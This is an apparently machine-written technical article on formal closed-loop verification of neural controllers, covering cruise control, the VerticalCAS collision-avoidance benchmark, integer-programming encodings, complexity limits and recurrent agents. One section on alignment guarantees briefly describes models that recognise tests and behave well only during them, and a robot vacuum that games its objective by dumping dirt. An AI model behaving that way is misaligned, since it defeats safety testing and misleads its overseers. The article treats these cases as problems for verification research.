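# Closed-loop verification of neural agents: how far it scales and whether it can guarantee alignment

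## What verifying an agent in a loop means

Closed-loop verification is a set of mathematical techniques for proving what a neural network will and will not do when it repeatedly acts on an environment. Each proof covers every starting state in a chosen set. The techniques come from formal methods, a field of computer science in which engineers state requirements mathematically and then prove that a design meets them. Chip designers use such proofs routinely, and a few notable software systems have them too. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers checked mathematically against a formal specification.

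Verification work on neural networks is more recent, and most of it covers small controllers that steer simulated cars, drones and aircraft. Some AI safety researchers want similar proofs about far larger models, including proofs about those models' goals. Whether the methods can extend that far depends on what such a proof contains.

### A car, a road and a loop

An agent is a neural network that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses an action. A common test case is adaptive cruise control, in which a network sets the acceleration of a car following another down a straight lane.

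The environment model describes mathematically how the environment's state changes after each action. In the version that *OVERT* (2021) uses to test a verification algorithm, the state consists of six numbers, namely the position, velocity and acceleration of each car. The lead car brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The agent and the environment model form the closed loop because the network's output changes the state, and the new state becomes the network's next input.

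A specification is the formal statement of what the closed loop must or must not do. For the car, *OVERT* requires a gap of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times the follower's speed in metres per second. At 30 metres per second, this is 52 metres. The follower must keep this gap at every step from 1 to 55. Those 55 steps are the horizon, the period the proof covers.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of such a loop in a general form:

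x′ = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here x is the current state and x′ the next one, F describes how the environment moves by itself, u is the network, B converts the network's output into a change in the state, and δ is the length of a time step. The term ε is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that may take any value in a given set, so one state can have many successors. If the car may start anywhere in some range, the equation gives a set of possible states at each later step, called the reachable set. Akinwande and colleagues count a system as safe if every starting state leads into a goal set within the horizon and the reachable set never includes an unsafe state.

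### Three inputs, and what a "yes" is worth

Formal verification takes three inputs: a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E), and the property to prove (Φ). These labels come from *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017). The verifier returns "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E, and "no" otherwise. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, a concrete run that ends in a violation. Some tools also attach a proof to a "yes".

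For the car, S is the network with its weights frozen, E is the equations of motion, and Φ is the rule about the gap. Seshia and colleagues recommend writing Φ for the whole car rather than writing separate specifications for its learned parts. A minimum distance is easy to write down, but it is hard to define formally what a camera network should recognise as a person.

A verifier's "yes" is always conditional. Russell and colleagues give the general form of the theorem as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." A verified agent can still go wrong if φ is false or ψ is the wrong requirement. For example, a proof that assumes the lead car brakes at 2 metres per second squared no longer applies if the real car brakes at 6. A following car that stops at the first opportunity and never moves again satisfies a requirement to keep a safe gap, but it is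 useless as a car. Engineers treat this second problem as a matter of validation ("Did I build the right system?"), which they distinguish from verification ("Did I build the system right?"). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes the same distinction.

Environment models usually include more behaviours than can really occur. Any property proved for such a model also holds in the real environment, but the verifier may raise false alarms about behaviours that never happen. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this approach works for a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and a model broad enough to cover everything would produce an overwhelming number of false alarms. They suggest looking for assumptions that the car can monitor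 as it drives, so that it can at least detect when the proof no longer applies.

*NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool of that name, shows how much the result depends on the inputs, even when the network's weights stay the same. Its cruise-control network has five layers of 20 neurons and picks an acceleration every tenth of a second. The network did well when the lead car started at 29 to 30 metres per second, but the follower came too close at some steps when the lead car started at 24 to 25. The network had been trained on a linear model of the car's motion and was markedly less safe on a nonlinear one.

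### Single passes and whole trips

An open-loop property concerns a single pass through the network, with no environment and no time. The standard example, which *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) also uses, is an image classifier that must keep giving the right label when someone adds noise to the picture. "Whenever the gap is under 20 metres and shrinking, the network brakes" is an open-loop property of the cruise control. It does not rule out a crash, because the braking may be too weak or come too late. Determining whether the car can crash requires an argument that includes its motion.

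Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, derived a closed-loop conclusion from an open-loop check. Their car has two state variables, the gap p and the relative speed v. If the strongest possible braking changes the relative speed at rate B, then cancelling v takes a distance of v²/(2B). A state is good if p is positive and 2Bp ≥ v², meaning that an emergency stop would still work. They first proved, in a logic built for physical systems, which accelerations keep a good state good until the next decision. It then remains to check, for single passes through the network, that it chooses one of those accelerations in every good state. If it does, a car that starts in a good state stays in good states forever. The good states are then an invariant, which is a set that contains the starting states and that the system never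 leaves.

With an invariant, a proof can cover an unbounded horizon, meaning any number of steps. The 55-step proof does not cover step 56, and, as Teuber and colleagues remark, the safety of a cruise control should not depend on the length of the trip. Verifiers that follow the loop step by step can rarely prove safety beyond a bounded horizon because their approximation errors compound. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, calls this limit fundamental.

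### Properties over time

"The car never gets too close" is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. "The car eventually settles at the driver's chosen speed" is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually happens. A recording of one crash refutes the safety property, but no finite recording can refute the liveness property, since the car might still settle later. Induction is enough to prove safety: the property holds at the start, and every step preserves it. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that liveness calls for a well-foundedness argument, which in practice means finding a quantity that shrinks as the system runs and cannot shrink forever. If the property has a deadline, as in "the car reaches the chosen speed within 100 steps", a finite recording can refute it.

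Researchers write such statements in temporal logic, which adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". The letters φ and ψ stand for any statement about the state.

| Formula | Read as | For the car |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | always φ | the gap is always long enough |
| F φ | eventually φ | the car at some point reaches its set speed |
| X φ | φ at the next step | the car is braking one step from now |
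| Xᵏ φ | φ after k steps | the car is at a standstill k steps from now |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | the car brakes until the gap is long enough |
| G F φ | again and again φ, without end | the car keeps returning to its set speed |

A subscript gives the range of steps, so G₁:₅₅ φ means that φ holds at every step from 1 to 55. The 55-step rule above has this form.

### Verifiers that can be trusted, and verifiers that always finish

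A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Many tools are sound but incomplete because they use an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If this set contains no unsafe states, the car is safe. If it does contain unsafe states, the car may be unable to reach any of them, so the tool has to return "unknown".

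Akinwande and colleagues describe branch-and-bound, the usual remedy for loose bounds. The verifier splits the problem into pieces, for example by narrowing the range of starting states or by treating a particular ReLU being on and off as separate cases (a ReLU is a unit that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise). It then computes tighter bounds for each piece and keeps splitting until it has proved every piece or found a real counterexample.

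Closed-loop tools often return "unknown". Teuber and colleagues ran four of them on 0.009% of the cruise-control states their own method covers. Three returned "unknown", and the fourth, NNV, proved safety for a tenth of a second. The benchmark was their own, so the comparison probably favors their method, but they tried between four and twelve configurations of each tool. Losing soundness is worse than losing completeness, and this happened when they trimmed the set of starting states to express the invariant question in NNV. The procedure then passed a network they already knew caused crashes.

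### Why testing many states is different

Their cruise-control network, which had four layers of 64 ReLUs, chose unsafe accelerations on about 3% of its inputs. They retrained it with extra practice runs that started in the regions the verifier had marked. After two rounds, they could certify the network for trips of any length, except at very small gaps, where they would rely on a backup brake.

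Ordinary testing might well have caught a 3% fault, but it missed a fault in another agent Teuber and colleagues trained, which steered an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, the agent flew a 30,000-step test without a crash, and they expected verification to show that it was safe or nearly so. The verifier found potentially unsafe actions across large parts of the input space. A crash required particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produced.

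Test results also predict behaviour in deployment only if conditions are similar. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that has driven a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions, but other drivers may become more aggressive around cars they know are automated. A proof covers every state in a set rather than a sample of them, but it misses anything the environment model leaves out.

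Falsification lies between the two. It is a directed search for one run that breaks the specification. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), it is easier than proof, works on larger systems and needs fewer assumptions. But failing to find such a run does not prove that none exists.

### What an alignment guarantee would need

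Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intended. Testing has an extra weakness here, because a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues gave this as one reason for wanting proofs. A proof over all inputs includes those on which the model would behave differently, so recognising a test doesn't help the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists awareness of being evaluated among the tendencies that now pose "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". The previous edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), had already made "guaranteed safety by design" a research priority, meaning systems that meet their specification either certainly or with a guaranteed probability.

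An alignment guarantee is a proof, under stated assumptions, that a model pursues its intended goals in every situation the proof covers. Each of the three inputs must meet a demanding requirement for such a proof to be possible.

The verifier must be able to handle the network. The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs, while large language models have billions of parameters. Manganaris and colleagues report that most current tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks of simple design. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues still called scalability the central obstacle, even for controllers.

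The environment model has to cover the conditions in which the agent will be deployed. Two numbers are enough to model a simplified car in a single lane, but the environment of an agent that writes software and talks to millions of people includes those people and every computer the agent can reach.

The specification also has to capture the intended goal. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to pick up as much dirt as possible and does so by dumping out its dirt and picking it up again. They add that nobody can verify the specification itself, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

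### The main families of method

Manganaris and colleagues sort the methods by the specifications they can handle, and find that those that handle richer specifications generally scale less well. Discrete abstraction replaces the continuous state space with a finite number of cells and checks every path through them. Reachability analysis starts from the whole set of initial states, over-approximates the states the loop can reach at each step, and checks whether any of them are unsafe. Certificate methods search for a function over states, such as a barrier that no trajectory crosses, whose one-step behaviour implies a property of entire trajectories.

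Other verifiers encode the question as constraints for a general-purpose solver. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) contrasts this approach with over-approximation because the solver treats the constraints exactly. The best-known version is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which searches for values, some of them whole numbers, that satisfy a list of linear constraints. The verifier writes the network, the environment model and a violation of the specification as a single list of constraints, using a 0 or a 1 to record whether each ReLU is off or on. If no values satisfy the whole list, the violation cannot happen.

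## A collision-avoidance system checked by integer programming

A mixed-integer linear programming solver can check an agent exactly if the network and the environment model are both small. The best-documented case is VerticalCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, based it loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X, the next generation of the warning systems that commercial aircraft must carry. ACAS X stores much of its decision logic in a large table of scores. A network trained to imitate such a table needs less memory, which is why, according to *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), collision avoidance became a test case for neural network verification. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural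 Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) presents VerticalCAS as a simple open-source stand-in, which will not itself be used in aircraft.

The system runs on one aircraft, the ownship, and tracks a second one, the intruder, which flies level. Four values describe an encounter:

- h, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship in feet, negative when the intruder is below
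- ḣ, the ownship's climb rate
- τ, the number of seconds until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation
- the previous advisory

Every second, VerticalCAS issues one of nine advisories, such as "clear of conflict", "do not climb" or "climb at least 1,500 feet per minute". It has one ReLU network for each possible previous advisory. Each network has three inputs (h, ḣ and τ), five hidden layers of 20 units, and nine outputs that score the possible advisories. The pilot receives the highest-scoring advisory.

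*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) adds a pilot to this loop, who obeys the advisory but chooses how hard to accelerate. After an order to climb, the pilot may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is 32.2 feet per second squared. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, with τ at 25 seconds. In the four test cases, the ownship is descending towards the intruder at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second. The specification requires the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically after k steps, whichever accelerations the pilot has chosen.

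### From one ReLU to a whole encounter

Let x be the number that enters a ReLU and y the number that leaves it, and suppose that x always lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u. Four linear constraints and one variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, describe the ReLU exactly:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u·δ

y ≤ x − l·(1 − δ)

Suppose that l is −3 and u is 5. If x is 2, δ can't be 0, because y would have to be at most 0 and at least 2. So δ must be 1, and the constraints leave only y = 2. If x is −1, δ can't be 1, because y would have to be at most −1 and at least 0. So δ must be 0, and y is 0.

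Tighter bounds help the solver run faster. A solver usually starts by letting δ take fractional values, which makes the problem easy, and tries δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately only where it has to. With the bounds above and x = 2, a fractional δ allows y to be as high as 3.125 instead of exactly 2. With bounds ten times as wide, y could reach 20. If both bounds have the same sign, x can't change sign, so the ReLU needs no δ.

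The rest of the network is easier. The input to each layer is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, which is already linear, and a few more 0-or-1 variables pick the right network and its highest score. The motion of the aircraft is linear too. If a is the pilot's acceleration, then one second later:

h′ = h − ḣ − a/2

ḣ′ = ḣ + a

τ′ = τ − 1

To cover k seconds, the verifier writes k copies of these constraints, each with fresh variables, and sets the state at the end of each copy equal to the state at the start of the next. It then adds constraints for the starting range (h between −133 and −129) and the violation (h between −100 and 100 at the end). Any solution is a counterexample that includes every state and advisory.

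The idea of chaining copies goes back to *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2018) by Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, who knew of no earlier method for closed loops with a neural agent. They tested it on an agent that balances a pendulum. Because a pendulum's equations contain sines and cosines, they trained small networks to approximate these functions and encoded those networks too. Each step added about 1,214 constraints, and eight steps took the solver between 77 and 150 seconds. Checking a single step showed that the agent had learned an asymmetric policy. In some states where the pendulum was falling to the left, the agent pushed it further left, but the solver found no equivalent states on the right. The proofs hold only for the approximated pendulum, and the effect of the approximation grows with the number of steps.

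In that first version each state had exactly one successor. Its agents were also memoryless, meaning that the network reacts only to the current state, and this remained true in 2020. (VerticalCAS gets around the restriction by storing its last advisory in the environment's state. Agents with a memory of their own need a different encoding.)

### Three choices every second

A pilot with three options per second can fly 3ᵏ different sequences in k seconds. Akintunde and colleagues handled this in two ways. The single-program method adds three 0-or-1 variables per step, one of which must be 1, and the solver finds their values. The size of this program grows only in proportion to k. The other method writes a separate program for every sequence, which makes 729 programs at six steps. Each program is simpler, a computer can work on several at once, and the search can stop as soon as one has a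 solution.

The case that distinguishes a careful pilot from a careless one is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the intruder starts at −129 feet, the ownship is descending at 22.5 feet per second, and the networks advise a climb at every step.

| Second | h at g/4 | Climb rate at g/4 | h at 7g/24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −129.0 | −22.50 | −129.0 |
| 1 | −110.5 | −14.45 | −111.2 |
| 2 | −100.1 | −6.40 | −102.8 |
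| 3 | −97.7 | +1.65 | −103.8 |

If the pilot accelerates at g/4, the ownship has just begun to climb by the third second, and the intruder is 97.7 feet below it, inside the 100-foot zone. If the pilot accelerates at 7g/24 under the same advisory, the gap never falls below 102 feet. The two accelerations differ by 1.3 feet per second squared, about 4% of g.

Mixed sequences show why a verifier has to look at all 27. Applying the update three times gives

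h(3) = h(0) − 3ḣ(0) − (2.5a₁ + 1.5a₂ + 0.5a₃),

so the first second's acceleration counts five times as much as the third's. A pilot who starts at g/4 and pulls harder only in the last second still ends up inside the zone, at −99.1 feet. If the advisory stays the same throughout, four of the 27 sequences lead into the zone from −129 feet, and all four begin with g/4.

### What it cost

At 19.5 feet per second the property is true at every step, so the verifier has to rule out every sequence. These are the times that Akintunde and colleagues measured on a desktop computer:

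| Steps | Separate programs | One after another | Eight at a time | Single program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.7 s | 0.6 s | 0.04 s |
| 2 | 9 | 5.4 s | 2.9 s | 4.4 s |
| 3 | 27 | 26 s | 11 s | 23 s |
| 4 | 81 | 110 s | 40 s | over 2 hours |
| 5 | 243 | 434 s | 146 s | over 2 hours |
| 6 | 729 | 2,174 s | 797 s | over 2 hours |

At the longer horizons, each extra step multiplies the sequential time by four or five, because the number of programs triples and each program gets larger. Parallel processing makes everything about three times faster, which is not enough to check one more step in the same time. Finding a counterexample is much faster than proving safety. At 22.5 feet per second, the sequential method found a counterexample at the third step in one second, since the first program it tried had a solution.

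The method can go beyond the limit of about six steps that this table suggests. In their next paper, *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) computed tighter bounds for every variable and left out networks that could not be active at a given step. With these changes, the single program, previously the slowest method, settled ten steps at 19.5 feet per second in 0.48 seconds. The separate programs took 170 seconds, mostly because there were so many to construct.

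The improvement was uneven. For descents of around 40 feet per second, where the starting states probably lie close to the line between safe and unsafe, the bounds stayed loose and the single program took up to 1,761 seconds for ten steps. At 43.5 feet per second, it reached its one-hour limit without finishing.

The old ranking held on a second problem, a 3-by-3 grid of ice on which an agent tries to walk to a goal tile but may slip to either side of its chosen direction. The single program had to use bounds wide enough to cover all three places where the agent might land, and it timed out at nine steps. The separate programs follow each slip exactly, and they finished nine steps in 33 seconds. The agent never fell through a hole, but it was not guaranteed to reach the goal within ten steps. Across both problems, the tightness of the bounds predicts the running time better than the number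 of steps does.

### The pilot in the 2026 competition

VerticalCAS is still used as a benchmark. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual friendly competition for closed-loop verifiers. Three of the four participating tools ran VerticalCAS over ten steps. None of the three took longer than 0.4 seconds on any case, and one of them, JuliaReach, took at most a few hundredths of a second.

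These tools solve an easier problem. Some verifiers cannot efficiently follow every choice the pilot might make, so the organisers allow them to fix the choice in advance, which leaves one sequence of choices to check instead of 59,049. Under the "middle" rule, the pilot always picks the central value, which is 7g/24 for a climb. Under the "worst" rule, the pilot always picks the value that brings the ownship closer to the intruder.

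The two rules lead to different results at only one of the four speeds, 22.5 feet per second. There, CORA and CROWN-Reach, the tools that ran both rules, proved the system safe with the middle choice and found a violation with the worst one. The hand calculation above shows why. JuliaReach ran only the middle rule, so its "verified" result for this case holds for a pilot who always makes the middle choice, but not for the pilots that the 2020 study considered.

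The worst rule matches the exhaustive results of Akintunde and colleagues at all four speeds, so it is a good shortcut in this benchmark, but it isn't a proof about all pilots. It picks the most dangerous acceleration one second at a time, which is the worst choice overall only while the advisory stays the same. A different acceleration puts the aircraft in a different state, where the networks may give worse advice.

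The exhaustive check has a smaller gap of the same kind, because it covers only three accelerations, while the pilot in the original system may choose any value between g/4 and g/3. For a plain safety property, the constraints could cover the whole range by treating acceleration as a continuous variable, but the 2020 encoding assumes that each state has finitely many successors.

### What the ten steps leave out

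A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same time. The specification does not include τ, so it can be violated while the intruder is still far away. In the violation at step 3, for example, τ is still 22 seconds and the ownship has already started to climb. A violation in this benchmark is therefore a warning sign rather than a collision, and a ten-step proof ends with τ at 15 seconds, well before the aircraft could collide.

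Julian and Kochenderfer did follow the encounter to the end. They divided the states into 3.65 million cells and used another verifier, Reluplex, to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell, which took 175 hours of processor time. They then started from all cells with τ = 40 and no previous alert, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach each second under every permitted acceleration. No reachable cell at τ = 0 overlapped the collision zone. Tracking whole cells over-approximates the reachable states, so this method can raise false alarms where integer programming would not, but it covers all 40 steps and the pilot's full range of accelerations. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) extended the approach to a companion system that gives horizontal advisories.

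The proof depends on what it assumes about the pilot. If the pilot may accelerate at up to g/2, the reachable cells overlap the collision zone and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof also fails if the pilot may react up to three seconds late. The ownship can then still be climbing on an old order when the system tells it to descend. It passes above the intruder, the system tells it to climb, and it follows the outdated order to descend. Adding a rule that forbids the system to reverse its advice more than once restored the proof. An analysis that assumes a fixed pilot could easily miss this danger, because it arises from the combination of the pilot's timing and the networks' changing advice.

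Another assumption is that the intruder flies level. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) uses a later version of VerticalCAS in which the intruder's vertical rate is a fourth input to each network.

Julian and Kochenderfer give the advisories in feet per minute, but the Imperial College papers and the competition report print "1500 ft/s", which is faster than sound. This is probably a slip in the text, but if the code had the same error, it would matter within ten steps. A pilot who starts from a descent of 22.5 feet per second and pulls up at g/4 reaches the intended climb rate of 25 feet per second after about six seconds and should then stop accelerating. With the wrong threshold, the pilot would keep accelerating away from the intruder. The system would then look safer than it is, and a verifier can't detect this kind of mistake.

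### How hard the problem is in general

The running times above come from particular networks. Complexity theory describes how the computation must grow in the worst case, and that growth depends on the property being verified.

A simpler case is a single network with no environment, where the problem is to decide whether any input in one given set produces an output in another. For ReLU networks, this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. All known algorithms for them take exponential time on some inputs.

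The first published proofs of this result had a gap. They used the input itself as the short proof of a "yes", but an input is a list of real numbers, and the argument didn't limit how many digits those might need. Akintunde and colleagues relied on the same step in 2018. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired the proof by instead using a list of which ReLUs are on. Fixing that list leaves a linear program, which computers solve quickly. A follow-up, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), stresses that nobody had reason to doubt the result itself. The repaired argument also shows that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs that can switch.

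Adding an environment and a limited horizon does not make plain safety much harder to check. Akintunde and colleagues proved that checking safety for k steps is coNP-complete. This is the counterpart of NP-completeness, with short proofs for "no" answers instead of "yes" answers. Here the short proof is one starting state and one sequence of pilot choices that leads to a violation. One such sequence refutes the property, even though there may be 3ᵏ possible sequences.

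Richer specifications are harder to verify. When a state has several successors, temporal logic needs two more symbols, A for "on every path" and E for "on some path". Engineers can then write requirements such as "whatever the pilot does in the first second, there is some action in the next that restores the gap". For specifications of this type with a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof turns a logical formula of the form "for every x there is a y such that..." into an agent and an environment. At each step the environment sets one variable to true or false, with A and E standing for "for every" and "there is", and at the end the network evaluates the formula. The exact difficulty lies between PSPACE and the paper's best upper bound, coNEXPTIME,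 where even a proof that the specification fails may be exponentially long.

Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm works in every case. Akintunde and colleagues proved this by building a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, inside the closed loop. The state holds four numbers, namely the machine's internal state, the symbol under its reading head, and the tape to the left and right of the head, each written as the digits of a decimal. Suppose the left part is 0.21, the symbol is 1 and the right part is 0.102. To write a 2 and move right, the loop computes

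new left part = (2 + 0.21)/10 = 0.221

new symbol = the whole-number part of 10 × 0.102 = 1

new right part = 1.02 − 1 = 0.02

The only difficult operation is taking the whole-number part of a value. A few ReLUs can do it, because the tape uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2 and the values never fall in the gaps where a continuous function would have to be wrong. The closed loop eventually reaches the accepting state exactly when the Turing machine halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it halts, so no verifier can decide all properties of this kind. The environment can carry out the whole computation without the agent doing anything, or the network can do it in a trivial environment.

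### What the theorems imply in practice

The undecidability theorem rules out a verifier that finishes for every agent and every unbounded property, but individual proofs are still possible, such as the invariant proof for the cruise control. Teuber and colleagues applied the same approach to vertical collision avoidance, starting from a set of manoeuvres that other researchers had proved safe. The 2018 study by Akintunde and colleagues uses a simpler method. It computes all states reachable within n steps, then all states reachable within n + 1. If the second set contains nothing new, the first already contains every state the system can reach. For some systems, new states keep appearing and the procedure runs forever.

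The theorem also assumes numbers with unlimited digits. Real computers store a fixed number of digits, so a digital closed loop has finitely many states and its properties are decidable in principle. This doesn't help much in practice, because there are far too many states to list.

The NP- and coNP-completeness results call for similar caution. One VerticalCAS network has 100 ReLUs and therefore up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, on-off patterns, but solvers don't go through them all because bounds rule out most of them at once. Between 2020 and 2021, the same ten-step question went from infeasible to solvable in half a second, though its worst-case complexity didn't change. Still, unless P = NP, every complete method will be slow on some networks, so a speedup on one network isn't guaranteed to carry over to others. The cases near the boundary of safety show that the slow networks need not be unusual.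 The theorems therefore mean that evidence from small networks, like the ones in this benchmark with 900 ReLUs in total, can't be extrapolated to large models. They don't prove that verifying a large model is impossible.

### Rounding errors

The method is mathematically exact, but the solver works with rounded numbers, so a result of "no solution" is weaker than a mathematical proof. All three Imperial College studies used Gurobi, a commercial solver. At its default setting, which the VerticalCAS experiments used, Gurobi treats a constraint as satisfied if the error is at most one millionth. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that rounding could in theory produce invalid results, but said they had not seen this happen.

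The 2020 paper may contain a harmless instance of this. It reports the violation at step 3 as −97.719 feet, but exact arithmetic with the permitted starting states and accelerations gives at most −97.725, the figure in the 2021 version. The 0.006-foot difference doesn't change the result here, because the true value is more than two feet inside the zone. One second earlier, however, the same aircraft clears the zone by only a tenth of a foot.

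Others have produced errors that do change the verdict. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes an efficient way to find inputs on which two verifiers' guarantees were false. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points to a problem that a perfect solver would not fix. The network on the aircraft also rounds, and its results depend on the hardware's precision and even on the order in which it adds numbers. A proof about a network that computes with real numbers may not hold for the one running on the aircraft.

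## Agents with memory and properties without a time limit

The agents in the VerticalCAS studies reacted only to the current state, and most proofs about them covered only a few steps. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) removed both restrictions. Its agents are recurrent neural networks, which carry information from each step to the next, and its specifications may use "always" and "eventually" without a deadline. The researchers tested the method on four standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, and moving several agents to landmarks. The agents had between 10 and 64 recurrent units, and each verification query had a time limit of 10,000 seconds (just under three hours).

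### What memory adds to the state

An agent needs memory when a single observation doesn't tell it enough. In Cart Pole, the agent sees the cart's position and the pole's angle, but not how fast either is changing. A memoryless network would push the same way whether an upright pole was falling left or right. A recurrent network can take earlier angles into account, because it keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state and updates it at every step:

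h′ = ReLU(W·o + V·h)

Here o is the current observation, h is the old hidden state, h′ is the new one, and W and V are weights learned in training. The network then computes its action from h′.

When an agent has memory, the environment's state alone no longer determines what happens next. The agent may push left in one run and right in another from the same state because its earlier observations differed. The verifier has to track both the environment's state x and the agent's hidden state h. For an agent with 32 recurrent units in an environment with four state variables, that means tracking 36 numbers instead of four.

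### Copying the network for every step

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) knew of no earlier method for verifying recurrent agents when they wrote *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. They turned the recurrent network into a feedforward one by unrolling it. The third action depends on three observations, so the unrolled network for step 3 contains three copies of the recurrent layer, each passing its hidden state to the next. Every step gets its own unrolled network, so checking a property over eight steps involves 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies.

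The unrolled networks also have to carry forward the observations they have not used yet, so the number of variables grows with the cube of the horizon. For a pendulum agent with 16 recurrent units, it rose from 273 at one step to 4,970 at eight. Another unrolling method needed 11,130 because it multiplied every observation by its weights at the start and so had to carry 16 numbers per observation instead of two.

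The method did find a real fault. The pendulum starts upright or leaning slightly to the right, and the specification limits how far left it may be after a given number of steps. In one counterexample, it starts upright and at rest, and the agent pushes it left three times in a row. It ends 0.046 radians left of vertical, just past the limit of π/70 (0.045), and is still falling.

Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, avoided most of the copying by representing the hidden state at each step as a set of variables. The constraints for the next step refer to these variables, so the hidden state does not have to be recomputed from the first observation. Each step adds only one copy of the network, so eight steps need eight copies rather than 36.

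### A quick pass before the exact one

The 2025 method keeps this encoding but first tries bound propagation, which takes less computation. The verifier records only the lowest and highest possible values of each number in the system, including those in the hidden state, and passes these bounds through the network and the environment one step at a time.

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny recurrent network. At every step it receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

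y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

z′ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z)

where z is the memory and starts at 0. The question is whether z can exceed 2. Since y₁ lies between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, the difference y₁ − y₂ is at most 1. By this reasoning z is at most 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. That proves the claim for two steps and leaves it unknown for three.

In fact z is always 0. y₁ is 1 only when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, and then y₂ is also 1. Bound propagation loses this connection between y₁ and y₂, and the memory carries the resulting error into the next step, where it grows. Integer programming keeps the connection and proves the claim for three steps too.

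Even when the bounds prove nothing, they can reduce the number of 0-or-1 variables. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the ReLU that computes y₂ doesn't need one. Hosseini and colleagues call this simplification adaptive splitting. Over three steps of the tiny network, it cuts these variables from nine to six and the on-off patterns from 512 to 64.

They measured the savings on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags in gusty wind. The agent has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The specification requires the craft's tilt after t steps to be below a limit, and they tried three limits: π/30, π/20 and π/10. These are the ranges of running times in seconds:

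| Steps | Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195–211 | 13–20 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Most of the improvement came from abandoning unrolling, which made verifying five steps about 100 times faster. The last two columns differ only in the quick pass and adaptive splitting. Together these gave a speedup of about four times at ten steps, according to the figures from Hosseini and colleagues, although they describe the gain at longer horizons as around an order of magnitude. Bound propagation alone settled every question at one and two steps, but none from step four on.

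Integer programming is exact, so every run that finished produced either a proof or a counterexample, and only the runs that timed out are inconclusive. As with the 2018 pendulum, the proofs and counterexamples hold only for an approximation of the system. Ten steps are also a small part of a landing, which usually takes hundreds.

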